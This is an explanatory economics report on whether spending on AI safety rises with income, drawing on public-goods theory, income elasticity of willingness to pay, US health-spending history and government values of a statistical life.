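# Does demand for AI safety rise with income? Willingness to pay for assurance and public funding of safety

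## What safety buyers pay for, and how demand can rise with income

Spending on AI safety is what individuals, companies, donors and governments pay to make harm from AI systems less likely, or to learn how likely it is. Like spending on medicine or clean air, it may change with income. Richer people can afford more protection and have more to lose. But they also have many other things to buy, so they may not spend the same share of their budget on safety, let alone a larger one.

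How safety spending changes with income matters more for AI than for most products, because AI may speed up economic growth. If societies spend a growing share of income on safety as they get richer, growth from AI would help pay for its safeguards. If the share falls, safety spending could rise every year and still grow more slowly than the economy, and more slowly than the risks if those grow with the amount of AI in use. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a mathematical model of how technology affects the chance of human extinction, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write that "Safety is a luxury," which in economics means a good whose share of income grows as income grows. Their optimistic conclusion depends on a condition about how people value extra consumption, explained below.

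### Private and public goods

Who will pay for a good depends heavily on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a seller can keep out people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods this way. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is excludable but not rival (a club good), and ocean fish are rival but not excludable. A stable climate is a public good because it is neither rival nor excludable, and it protects everyone whether or not they paid. Money for AI safety buys private, club and public goods, often in the same transaction.

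An audit is an independent party's examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for the most capable systems. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Philanthropists and the audited companies currently pay for most of this kind of work, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine will start approving them without real scrutiny. An audit gives the company a private good, a credential that can win customers and government contracts. Customers also benefit, since one credible report spares each of them a separate investigation. If the audit leads the company to fix a dangerous flaw,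 it also provides a public good by making people who never use the product safer.

Assurance is the wider term for evidence, from audits, tests or certificates, that justifies confidence in a system's safety. The companies that build or deploy AI usually buy it, often because someone else wants to see it. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, names investors, insurers and procurement teams as sources of that demand. A confidential assurance report is close to a club good because it is useful to everyone allowed to read it but unavailable to anyone else.

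A guarantee, such as a warranty or an insurance policy, is a promise to compensate for harm the system causes. The customer pays for this private good through the product's price or an insurance premium. A guarantee moves the cost of an accident from one party to another, and it lowers the chance of an accident only if the guarantor requires precautions. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

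Safety research is the opposite, because once a researcher publishes a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in a model, any developer can use it, including those who contributed nothing. Developers, donors and governments fund this research. Some safety work also makes systems more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability. This gives a developer a private reason to fund the work, and sometimes a reason to keep the results to itself.

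In public testing, a government body examines models at taxpayers' expense, as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. Brundage and colleagues report that these two bodies' tests before release found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such testing lowers the risk to the public and gives developers the benefit of expert work.

### Willingness to pay

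Willingness to pay is the most a person or society would give up to get something, here a lower risk or proof of safety. Economists measure it by asking people in surveys what they would pay (stated preference) or by inferring it from what they buy (revealed preference), as when a driver pays extra for a safer car.

The usual unit for valuing risks of death is the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death that year, and together they would pay $10 million for it, which is the value of a statistical life. This figure adds up many small payments for small reductions in risk. It does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from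 certain death.

### The arithmetic of income elasticity

Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending, or willingness to pay, changes when income rises by 1 percent. Kleckner and Neumann (1999), in *Recommended Approach to Adjusting WTP Estimates to Reflect Changes in Real Income*, a memo to EPA, give the standard labels. A good is inferior if its elasticity is negative, meaning that people buy less of it as they get richer. It is a necessity if its elasticity is between 0 and 1, and a luxury if its elasticity is above 1.

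Suppose a country has an income of 100 and spends 1 on safety, so its safety share is 1 percent. If the elasticity ε is constant, spending at income Y equals (Y/100)^ε. The table shows the results when income doubles and when it rises tenfold.

| Income elasticity | Spending at income 200 | Share of income | Spending at income 1,000 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71% | 3.16 | 0.32% |
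| 1 | 2 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41% | 31.6 | 3.16% |

Spending rises in every row, so all three elasticities are consistent with rich countries spending more on safety than poor ones. Only the share of income spent on safety distinguishes them. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of two after income doubles and by a factor of ten after it grows tenfold. Faster growth doesn't change these figures, but the economy reaches them sooner. Tenfold growth takes about 116 years at 2 percent a year and about 24 years at 10 percent.

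A falling share is harmless if the cost of adequate safety grows more slowly than safety spending. Income is also not necessarily the cause when the share rises. Laws can force spending up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires the companies that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified assessors. Accidents can also have an effect, and Brundage and colleagues observe that in many industries independent oversight began only after major disasters. Isolating the effect of income means holding such factors constant, which is hard over decades. Most studies instead compare richer and poorer people at a single date. Kleckner and Neumann relied on such comparisons and warned that they are only a proxy for what happens as a whole country grows richer.

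### The value of an extra dollar

Willingness to pay for safety may rise faster than income. The usual explanation is the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

Willingness to pay for survival is roughly the value of surviving divided by the value of an extra dollar. If a person's income doubles, surviving is worth the same as before, and each dollar is worth a quarter as much (γ = 2), the person will give up four times as many dollars for the same reduction in risk, or twice as large a share of income. At γ = 1, an extra dollar loses only half its value, so willingness to pay grows about in line with income, or slightly faster because a richer life is worth somewhat more.

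The same number, γ, determines how much danger people would accept in exchange for growth. Clancy's *When technology goes bad* retells an example from the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises growth in income per person from 2 to 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction (γ = 1), people would choose to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for an income more than fifty times as large. A higher γ makes this gamble less attractive because the extra income adds less satisfaction.

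The wealth effect also depends on the type of harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it disappears in models where a catastrophe reduces consumption proportionally. In those models, rich and poor societies would give up the same fraction of their consumption to avoid losing, for example, a tenth of it. By that reasoning, a richer society might spend a larger share of its income on preventing extinction but the same share on preventing AI-enabled fraud.

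### Two income elasticities

Economists use "income elasticity" for two quantities, and much confusion about luxuries comes from mixing them up. The income elasticity of demand applies to goods that people can buy freely, and measures how much more they buy at a given price when their income rises. The income elasticity of willingness to pay applies to a fixed amount of a good, and measures how many more dollars people would give up for it when their income rises. Nobody can buy a personal quantity of clean air or of government AI testing. Everyone gets the level the government provides, so surveys about public goods measure the elasticity of willingness to pay.

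Flores and Carson (1997), in *The Relationship between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, showed that knowing one of these elasticities is not enough to infer the size or even the sign of the other. In the working-paper version, Flores and Carson (1995) illustrate this with bread. A rich person may want proportionately more loaves than a poor person without being willing to pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

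In the simplest case, with one public good and all market goods lumped together, their result for a small improvement is:

income elasticity of willingness to pay = income elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily market goods can replace the public good. Suppose protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks has an income elasticity of demand of 1.5, which makes it a luxury in the ordinary sense. If people can largely replace public protection with private security software, and the elasticity of substitution is 3, the income elasticity of their willingness to pay is only 0.5. If private substitutes are poor and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the income elasticity of willingness to pay rises to 3. Protection against extinction has no obvious market substitute, which is some reason to expect a high income elasticity of willingness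 to pay for it, though the formula does not give its value.

Researchers who assume a particular form of preferences can also work backwards from the income elasticity to the elasticity of substitution. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023), a statistical synthesis of earlier studies, found an income elasticity of 0.59 for ecosystem services and inferred an elasticity of substitution of 1.70.

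The link is even weaker when there are many public goods. Flores and Carson define a person's full budget as cash income plus the value of all the public goods that person already receives. Because cash is only part of this budget, the income elasticity of willingness to pay is lower, and they expect it to usually fall below 1 even for luxuries. The elasticity can be negative if two public goods are strong complements. Flores and Carson therefore think it is misleading to classify a public good as a luxury or a necessity based on willingness to pay. Many economists do so anyway. Dupoux and Martinet (2022), for instance, use that measure to define a luxury environmental good.

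In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the claim that safety is a luxury is about how much safety a planner buys for everyone. A survey about a fixed safety programme measures what people would pay for a set amount. An income elasticity below 1 in such a survey would therefore not refute the model, and the model does not predict what the survey would find.

### Why willingness to pay may not become spending

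A society can value safety highly and still spend little on it. One cause is free riding, which means enjoying a good that others have paid for. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of ten developers. Together they value it at $30 million, but none would gain by paying for it alone. If growth doubles its worth to $6 million each, that is still true. At $12 million each, any one of them would rather fund the whole project than go without it, although each would still prefer that a rival paid. Rising income can therefore leave spending flat for a long time and then raise it suddenly.

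Blomquist and colleagues apply a similar idea to states. A great power may have enough at stake to provide some safety whatever others do, but acting alone may also intensify a race.

Private buyers often cannot judge what they are getting. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British assurance market at over £1 billion and calls the quality of its goods and services "currently unclear". Brundage and colleagues describe how careful developers can end up paying for real precautions while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost. Even a rich customer who cannot tell them apart has little reason to pay the careful developer more.

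Even well-informed customers pay mainly to protect themselves. A bank that buys an AI system will pay to avoid errors in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop criminals from using the same model against a hospital. The hospital and its patients would pay something for those safeguards, but they are not party to the sale. Unless liability or regulation makes the price reflect their losses, growth in the bank's income does little to protect them.

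Nine cases give evidence on how much these obstacles limit spending and how strongly income raises it. American health spending, the dollar values that governments put on a saved life, and the demand for clean air have been measured for decades. Charles Jones's estimate of how much to spend against AI extinction risk and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model calculate what a society should be willing to sacrifice for safety. The other four cases concern spending on AI safety itself: what individuals pay for safer AI services, what companies pay for audits, certificates and insurance, what governments give to bodies such as the AI Security Institute, and what AI developers and donors spend.

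## Why health spending has grown faster than income in the United States

People buy medical care largely to lower their chance of dying or falling ill. The US government has tracked this spending by a consistent method since 1960. Health spending rose from 5.0 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1960 to 17.4 percent in 2013 (Catlin and Cowan 2015, *History of Health Spending in the United States, 1960-2013*). The latest official figure is 18.0 percent for 2024, or $15,474 per person (federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *NHE Fact Sheet*).

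The share of income that Americans spend on health has more than tripled while the country grew much richer. This would happen if health were a luxury good, meaning one that people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer, but other causes could produce the same pattern. The table divides the growth rate of health spending by the growth rate of income, using figures from Catlin and Cowan, adjusted for inflation.

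| Period | Health spending, growth per year | GDP, growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 1966–73 | 7.2% | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| 1974–82 | 5.8% | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| 1983–92 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| 1993–99 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.1 |
| 2000–02 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 2.7 |
| 2003–07 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| 2008–13 | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.7 |

The ratio of health spending growth to income growth has varied more than it would if income alone drove spending with a constant elasticity. It was lowest in the 1990s, when the economy grew quickly but insurers' managed care plans bargained for discounts and steered patients away from expensive hospital stays. It was highest when economic growth was weak, partly because health spending takes two or three years to respond to a recession. We can't tell from national data how much of the rise in health spending was caused by rising income.

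### The value of another year of life

The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones think rising income could explain most of the growth in health spending as a share of income. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), they treat this growth as a sensible choice by people who are getting richer. An extra dollar is worth less as consumption rises, but an extra year of life keeps its value because it gives people a whole new year in which to consume. As their incomes rise, people therefore do better by moving money from consumption to survival. Jones and others later applied the same logic to extinction risk.

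The argument can be made exact. Let u(c) be the satisfaction a person gets from a year in which they consume c, with death counting as zero. Someone who expects to live x more years at that level has a lifetime satisfaction of x·u(c). A small fraction ε of an extra year adds ε·u(c). Paying an amount p for it, out of one year's consumption, costs p·u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar. At the most the person would pay, the gain equals the cost, so:

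value of a year of life = p/ε = u(c)/u′(c)

Take u(c) = 6 − 1/c as an example. The value of an extra unit of consumption is then 1/c², so γ is 2.

| Yearly consumption | Satisfaction, u(c) | Value of an extra unit, u′(c) | Value of a year of life | Multiple of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 0.0625 | 92 | 23 |

When consumption doubles from 1 to 2, a year of life becomes only 10 percent more satisfying, so nearly all of the increase from 5 to 22 comes from the falling value of additional consumption. The 22 is a rate for small changes, since someone who consumes 2 a year can't give up 22 in that year. This person would pay about 0.022 for an extra thousandth of a year (roughly nine hours).

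The 6 in the example is the constant b in Hall and Jones's general form, u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and it sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Many earlier studies left b out. Without it, any γ above 1 makes satisfaction negative, so death would be preferable to life at every income. Those studies therefore assumed a γ below 1, which makes the value of a year of life the same multiple of consumption for rich and poor. Including b allows a higher γ, and the value of a year of life then grows at least γ times as fast as consumption. If γ = 1 and u(c) = 5 + ln(c), for example, a year of life is again worth 5 at a consumption of 1, but the multiple rises only from 5 to 5.7 when consumption doubles.

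### From the value of life to the health share

A high value on extra years raises spending only if money can buy them. In the simplest version of the model, a person divides income between health spending h and other consumption c, and life expectancy depends on h. The best division satisfies:

h/c = η_h/η_c

Here η_h is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent, and η_c is the percentage by which satisfaction rises when consumption rises by 1 percent. In the example above, η_c falls from 1/5 to 1/11 as consumption goes from 1 to 2. If η_h stays at 0.05, the best share of income to spend on health rises from 20 to 35 percent. If η_h instead halves over the same range because of diminishing returns to medicine, the share rises only to 22 percent. Hall and Jones describe this as a race between the falling value of consumption and the falling returns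 to medicine.

To find out which is stronger, they estimated returns to health spending from American death rates and spending in 20 age groups between 1950 and 2000. They had to assume how much of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides was due to medicine, and chose two-thirds, attributing the rest to things like education and cleaner air. On that assumption, 1 percent more health resources improves health status (the inverse of the death rate) by 0.25 to 0.40 percent among infants and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04 percent among the very old. Returns diminish slowly enough that the health share keeps rising when γ is 2.

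By the same estimates, preventing one more death among people in their early forties cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars. The cost rose twelvefold while resources per person roughly tripled, which implies an elasticity of about 2.1 and fits γ = 2 well. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost of saving one more life equals what people would pay for it only if patients weigh the cost of treatment, and insured patients mostly don't.

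### The forecast and what has happened since

In most of the model's runs, the best health share exceeds 30 percent by 2050, about twice its level in 2000. The results range from 23 to 45 percent. Whether the best share rises or falls depends on γ. When γ is barely above 1, the share declines over time because the returns to medicine fall faster than the value of consumption. Hall and Jones take γ = 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, none of which concerns health.

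Two things complicate comparing the model's results with actual spending. The model calculates what a planner who cares equally about everyone alive should spend, which may differ from what Americans do spend. It also measures health spending as a share of consumption plus government purchases, leaving out investment. That share was 15.4 percent in 2000, while the share of GDP was 13.4 percent, according to figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health spending as a percentage of GDP*. If the ratio between the two measures stays the same, a forecast of 30 percent corresponds to about 26 percent of GDP.

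Health spending's share of GDP rose quickly to 17.3 percent in 2010, then gained less than one percentage point by 2024. Official projections have it rising to 18.7 percent in 2026 and 20.6 percent in 2034 (Rakshit, Telesford and colleagues, *How much is health spending expected to grow?*). To reach 26 percent by 2050, it would then have to rise by about a third of a percentage point a year, compared with an average of a fifth of a point a year between 2000 and 2024. Spending is therefore behind the forecast, but not by enough to refute it. Projections of this kind have also been badly wrong before. In 1991, government analysts expected health care to reach 22.7 percent of GDP by 2020, according to the think tank CEPR (2019).

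Health spending's share of income barely rose after 2010 even though the economy kept growing, which fits the theory poorly. Hall and Jones could reply that their model describes the best share to spend on health, and that institutions may hold actual spending below it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to test against national totals.

### A test with oil prices

Hall and Jones acknowledged that studies of individual Americans had found income elasticities well below 1, but they argued that insurance hid the effect of income and predicted that better data would reveal it. *Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) tested that prediction. Comparing rich and poor places would have been misleading. A healthy population may earn more and need less care, which hides the effect of income, while better insurance in rich places exaggerates it. The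 study therefore needed changes in income that were unrelated to health.

The study uses swings in the price of oil, which rose from $3.35 a barrel in 1970 to $37.38 in 1980, then fell to $15.04 in 1986. These swings raised and then lowered incomes in places with oil, and geology determined which places had it. The study follows 99 local economies, each a group of counties, across the American South from 1970 to 1990, including 69 that had no large oil field. During the boom of the 1970s, income rose 3.6 percent more in an area whose oil reserves were one standard deviation larger.

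Acemoglu and colleagues first predicted each area's income from the world oil price multiplied by local oil reserves, then measured how hospital spending responded to that predicted part of income. Their method removes permanent differences between areas and anything that affected all areas in the same year. It assumes that, without the oil shocks, hospital spending would have grown at similar rates in areas with large and small oil reserves. Oil booms attracted young workers, who seldom need a hospital, so the researchers weighted each area's population by how much hospital care people of each age typically use.

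The estimated income elasticity of hospital spending is 0.72, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.13. The estimate is 0.80 with no adjustment for migration and 0.67 with a simple adjustment for population. The plain correlation between local income and hospital spending over the same years is about zero, which shows that such correlations can be very misleading. The same method gives elasticities above 1 for goods like recreation, so it can detect luxury goods.

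Real income per person roughly doubled between 1960 and 2005. At an elasticity of 0.72, this should have lowered the health share from 5 percent to about 4 percent. Even at 1.13, the top of the interval, rising income explains only half a percentage point of the 11-point increase. Income alone could explain the whole increase only if the elasticity were about 2.5. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that higher income accounts for about 15 percent, and at most a quarter, of the rise in real health spending per person.

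Some of the study's limitations seem minor. It covers only hospitals, which receive about two-fifths of health spending, but other health spending has grown at roughly the same rate. It also uses annual changes, but using ten-year changes instead gave almost the same estimate.

A more serious limit is that nearly all of the income gain from oil came from more people having jobs, at roughly unchanged wages. Nationally, about half of income growth since 1960 came from higher wages. In Hall and Jones's explanation, health spending rises because people who already live comfortably get richer and run out of other good uses for the money. A boom that gives jobs to unemployed people raises average income without making comfortable people much richer. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the elasticity rises with income across areas, but they grant that such data could miss an effect among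 individuals. They also say that their estimate reflects American insurance and policy, so it does not directly settle whether health is a luxury in people's preferences.

### Why comparisons between countries give higher numbers

Since Joseph Newhouse's 1977 study, comparisons between countries have tended to find income elasticities of health spending above 1, while comparisons between individuals in the same country usually find small or even negative ones. These results, which Acemoglu and colleagues review, can all be correct because the relationship between income and health spending can differ between countries and individuals.

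When one insured person gets a raise, the local hospital stays the same and the insurer still pays most of the bill, so there is little reason for their health spending to change. In a 1970s experiment, the research organisation RAND gave some families an unexpected bonus of up to $250 and found no significant effect on their use of care. But the bonus was small and temporary, and a later study comparing older Americans with different incomes found that prescription drug use rose by a larger percentage than income (an elasticity above 1).

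When a whole region gets richer, its hospitals can also hire better staff or buy new equipment. The oil study found some of this. Hospitals in booming areas employed a larger proportion of highly trained nurses, although they did not clearly admit more patients or add beds. A richer country can do more still, by paying for medical research or extending public insurance. In the model behind the oil study, the effects add up:

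national elasticity = individual effect + effect through local hospitals + effect through national technology and policy

The estimate of 0.72 includes the first two terms but not the third, because a new drug or a change to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, reaches every region at about the same time, and the method removes whatever all regions share. Differences between countries can include all three terms, so an elasticity above 1 between countries is compatible with one below 1 between regions of the American South.

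Comparisons between countries may still overstate the effect of income on health spending. Richer countries tend to have older populations, which need more care, and they pay nurses and doctors more, so the same treatment costs more. Nobody has found an equivalent of the oil shocks for whole countries that would isolate the effect of national income.

### Technology, insurance and the cost of services

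Most economists regard new medical technology as a major cause, or the main one, of the rising share of income spent on health care. A treatment that did not exist in 1960 can add to spending today even if patients are no richer, especially if it keeps people alive who then need further care.

Insurance may also explain some of the growth. American patients paid 48 percent of health spending out of their own pockets in 1960, according to Catlin and Cowan, and CMS puts the figure for 2024 at 11 percent. Someone who pays $11 towards a $100 treatment has reason to accept it even if it is worth only $20 to them. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, both began in 1966, and a surge in the use of care followed. Insurance may also encourage companies to invent expensive treatments, since they can expect insurers to pay for them. Acemoglu and colleagues find this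 plausible and add that other rich countries may have imported those treatments. The average health share in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 3.7 percent in 1960 to 8.7 percent in 2013.

The economist William Baumol proposed a third explanation in 1967, based on slow productivity growth in services. Suppose factory workers' output and wages both double, while a nurse can still look after only as many patients as before. Hospitals have to match that raise or lose nurses to the factories, so an hour of nursing costs twice as many manufactured goods as it used to. If people keep buying the same amount of nursing, the country spends a larger share of its income on health and gets no more protection for it.

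A rough estimate from Catlin and Cowan's figures is that rising relative prices account for about half of the increase in health spending's share of GDP between 1961 and 2013. Health care prices rose by 4.7 percent a year and prices in general by 3.5 percent, a gap of 1.2 points. The volume of care grew by 4.4 percent a year and real GDP by 3.1 percent, a gap of 1.3 points. *Rising share of health spending in GDP largely driven by prices*, from the Washington think tank EPI, gives prices a larger role, using data that end in 2016. The balance has since shifted, and CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the growth of 2023 and 2024 mainly to greater use of care. These figures don't establish that Baumol was right about the cause, because hospitals with little competition can also raise prices, and price indices may count better treatment as more expensive treatment.

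The oil study probably misses part of Baumol's effect. Wages in the booming areas hardly changed, so hospitals there had less need to raise pay than they would when the whole country grows richer. This would make the national elasticity higher than 0.72, but the extra spending would reflect higher costs rather than a stronger desire for health.

### Whether income drives technology and policy

Hall and Jones reply that new technology is only the immediate cause. Doctors don't have to use a treatment just because someone has invented it, and companies invent expensive treatments because they expect people to want them. The health share has risen in nearly every advanced country, under very different insurance systems. Hall and Jones take this as a sign of a common cause, which they think is the rising value of life. Public insurance may also be only an immediate cause, since voters in a richer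 country can better afford it.

Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that rising income stimulated medical technology. The first is that companies develop products for markets that are growing relative to others, so if health spending rises less than in proportion to income, income growth should draw inventors towards other industries. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's *On-line Appendix for Income and Health Spending* (2011) models this argument. The main exception is a market so small that medical research is unprofitable until income passes some threshold, which they consider implausible after a century of steady medical progress. The second reason is that hospitals in booming areas should have adopted new equipment faster, and the study found no sign that they did.

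The first answer is partly circular, because it relies on an elasticity from a regional comparison that excludes national effects to argue that those effects are small. The evidence on adoption is more direct but uneven. The estimate for the total number of technologies in use is fairly precise and close to zero, while those for open-heart surgery and radioisotope therapy are so imprecise that they rule out almost nothing.

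The study offers some indirect evidence on policy. Grouping the data by state, which includes the decisions of state governments in the estimate, gives an elasticity of 0.55, no higher than before. Medicare spending per person enrolled grew by 7.9 percent a year between 1975 and 2005, hardly faster than the 7.6 percent for health spending per person overall, so the country does not seem to have become especially generous to Medicare patients as it grew richer. But these figures begin a decade after Congress created the programme, so they cannot show whether prosperity helped to create it.

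Local incomes can explain an elasticity of at most 1.13, but the national record would require 2.5. National effects of income may explain some of the difference, and rising costs, insurance and scientific progress unrelated to income presumably explain much of the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues know of no convincing way to separate these effects, because national income changes at the same time as science and federal law. If income raises health spending mainly through research and public insurance, growth raises the share spent on safety only in countries with institutions that turn wealth into spending. Governments financed 23 percent of American health spending in 1960 and 43 percent in 2013.

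## The dollar value that governments put on a saved life

When an American agency considers a safety rule, such as a requirement for stronger car roofs, it estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent, multiplies this by the value of a statistical life, and compares the result with the cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value at $14.2 million. A rule that costs $500 million and prevents 40 deaths costs $12.5 million per death, so it passes. At a value of $10 million it would fail. If officials raise the value as the country grows richer, more safety rules pass the test. How far they should raise it depends on how much willingness to pay for survival rises with income (its income elasticity), which economists have been trying to measure for decades.

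### Estimating the value from wages and surveys

Nobody sells a small reduction in the risk of death by itself, so economists infer its price from other choices, most often from wages. Loggers and roofers die at work more often than clerks, and employers have to pay something extra to fill dangerous jobs. A hedonic wage study estimates this premium by comparing pay across jobs with different death rates, holding constant things like education and experience. A typical equation is:

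ln(wage) = a + b × risk + other characteristics of the worker and the job

Suppose risk is measured in deaths per 100,000 workers per year, and b is 0.002. One more death per 100,000 is then associated with 0.2 percent higher pay, or $120 a year for someone earning $60,000. Together, 100,000 such workers would receive an extra $12 million a year for accepting one more expected death each year, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million.

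This equation makes the premium a fixed percentage of pay, so the value of a saved life automatically doubles when pay doubles. Researchers therefore can't learn the income elasticity from a single estimate of b and have to compare estimates from different studies, countries, decades or parts of the wage distribution.

Wage studies have well-known weaknesses. Workers may misjudge the risks they run. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or remote too, and part of the wage premium may compensate for that. Highly capable workers can get jobs that are safer and better paid, which makes the premium for risk look smaller. Some newer studies reduce this last problem by following the same people as they change jobs. A federal census that classifies each fatal work injury by industry and occupation also gives researchers better data on deaths.

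Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researcher can describe the risk exactly. But the answers are hypothetical, and the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that the amounts people say they would pay often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If someone says they would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $600 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000, their value of a statistical life is $5 million or $3 million, depending on which question the survey asked.

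The official value also depends on which studies the department uses. In 2013, on the advice of five economists, it relied only on recent wage studies that used the census of fatal injuries. It averaged nine of them, with values from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, and got $9.1 million. It left out two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, because it found them implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million. Leaving them out is defensible, and the researcher who produced one of them agreed that his figure was very high, but the official value therefore partly reflects a prior view of what is plausible.

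These values apply only to small risks. At $14.2 million per statistical life, simple multiplication implies that a person would pay $1.42 million to escape a 10 percent chance of death, which is more than most people have. The Department of Transportation warns that the method stops working once the payment is a substantial part of a year's income. That warning also applies when economists use such a figure to value protection against extinction.

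### How the Department of Transportation updates its value

Each year the department adjusts its 2012 value using this formula:

VSL now = VSL in base year × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real income now ÷ real income then)^ε

VSL is the value of a statistical life, real income is employees' median weekly earnings, adjusted for inflation, and ε is the income elasticity, which the department sets at 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23 percent and real earnings by 1.79 percent, so the new value was $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million.

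*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) reports that the Department of Transportation's first value, in 1993, was $2.5 million. The department's later guidance put it at $6.2 million (Department of Transportation, 2011). Two years later the value rose nearly 50 percent, to $9.1 million, mostly because of a change in the studies used, since Americans' incomes had not grown that much. From 2012 to 2025 the value rose by 56 percent, but consumer prices rose by about 40 percent, so the real increase was only about 11 percent.

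Until 2013 the department used an elasticity of 0.55, from a 2003 review of wage studies by Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. Newer research pointed to about 1.5. The department found the literature "somewhat unsettled" and adopted 1.0 in Rivkin's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*. *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Putnam and Coes, 2021) kept the method. The official value rises in proportion to earnings because officials assume an elasticity of 1.0, so its history is not evidence about the true elasticity.

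At recent growth rates, the assumed elasticity hardly matters. The 2015 value would have been $9.5 million with an elasticity of 0.55 and $9.7 million with 1.44. But if real earnings rose tenfold, today's $14.2 million would become about $50 million with an elasticity of 0.55, $142 million with 1, and $391 million with 1.44.

The choice of income measure would also matter more in a fast-growing economy. The department uses median earnings, which exclude income from capital, because they reflect the circumstances of a typical traveller. If AI made the country much richer but most of the gains went to the owners of companies and computers, the official value of safety could stay nearly flat.

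### How other agencies do it

EPA has long used a different set of studies. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2010) fitted a probability distribution to a list of published estimates, with a mean of $7.4 million and a standard deviation of $4.7 million in 2006 dollars. EPA (2024) kept these values as the default. The agency's air office used a lower value between 2004 and 2008. To adjust for income growth, EPA's air analyses have usually relied on Kleckner and Neumann's memo, which recommended an income elasticity of 0.40 for risks of death.

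The US health department gives its analysts low, central and high values for a statistical life. *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) explains how to adjust them for changes in prices and real income. The Department of Homeland Security uses the transport department's value, according to *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024). The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult rate, then reversed the decision in February 2026, according to *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (PolicyRisk, 2026).

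The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, sets the "value of a prevented fatality" at about £2 million. This figure is based on surveys from the 1990s, and the transport ministry raises it in line with GDP per head, which amounts to an income elasticity of 1. The Green Book also discounts future health gains by 1.5 percent a year, compared with 3.5 percent for most other benefits. The lower rate for health follows the same reasoning as Hall and Jones's model, in which extra money loses value as people get richer but extra years of life do not.

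Officials generally use the elasticity to adjust the value of a saved life over time, not to vary it between people. The transport department uses the same value for everyone in a given year, whatever their income or age.

### Estimates of the income elasticity

Most estimates come from meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) assembled 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 wage studies in 14 countries. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly more than 1 among the other countries. Masterman and Viscusi (2018) used surveys instead and again found an elasticity close to 1 between countries.

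Hristos Doucouliagos, Tom Stanley and Viscusi had reached a lower figure in 2014. They collected 101 estimates of the elasticity from 14 earlier meta-analyses. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results, they put the elasticity between 0.25 and 0.63. The studies differ in method and come mostly from rich countries, so a modest effect of income is hard to separate from the effects of other differences.

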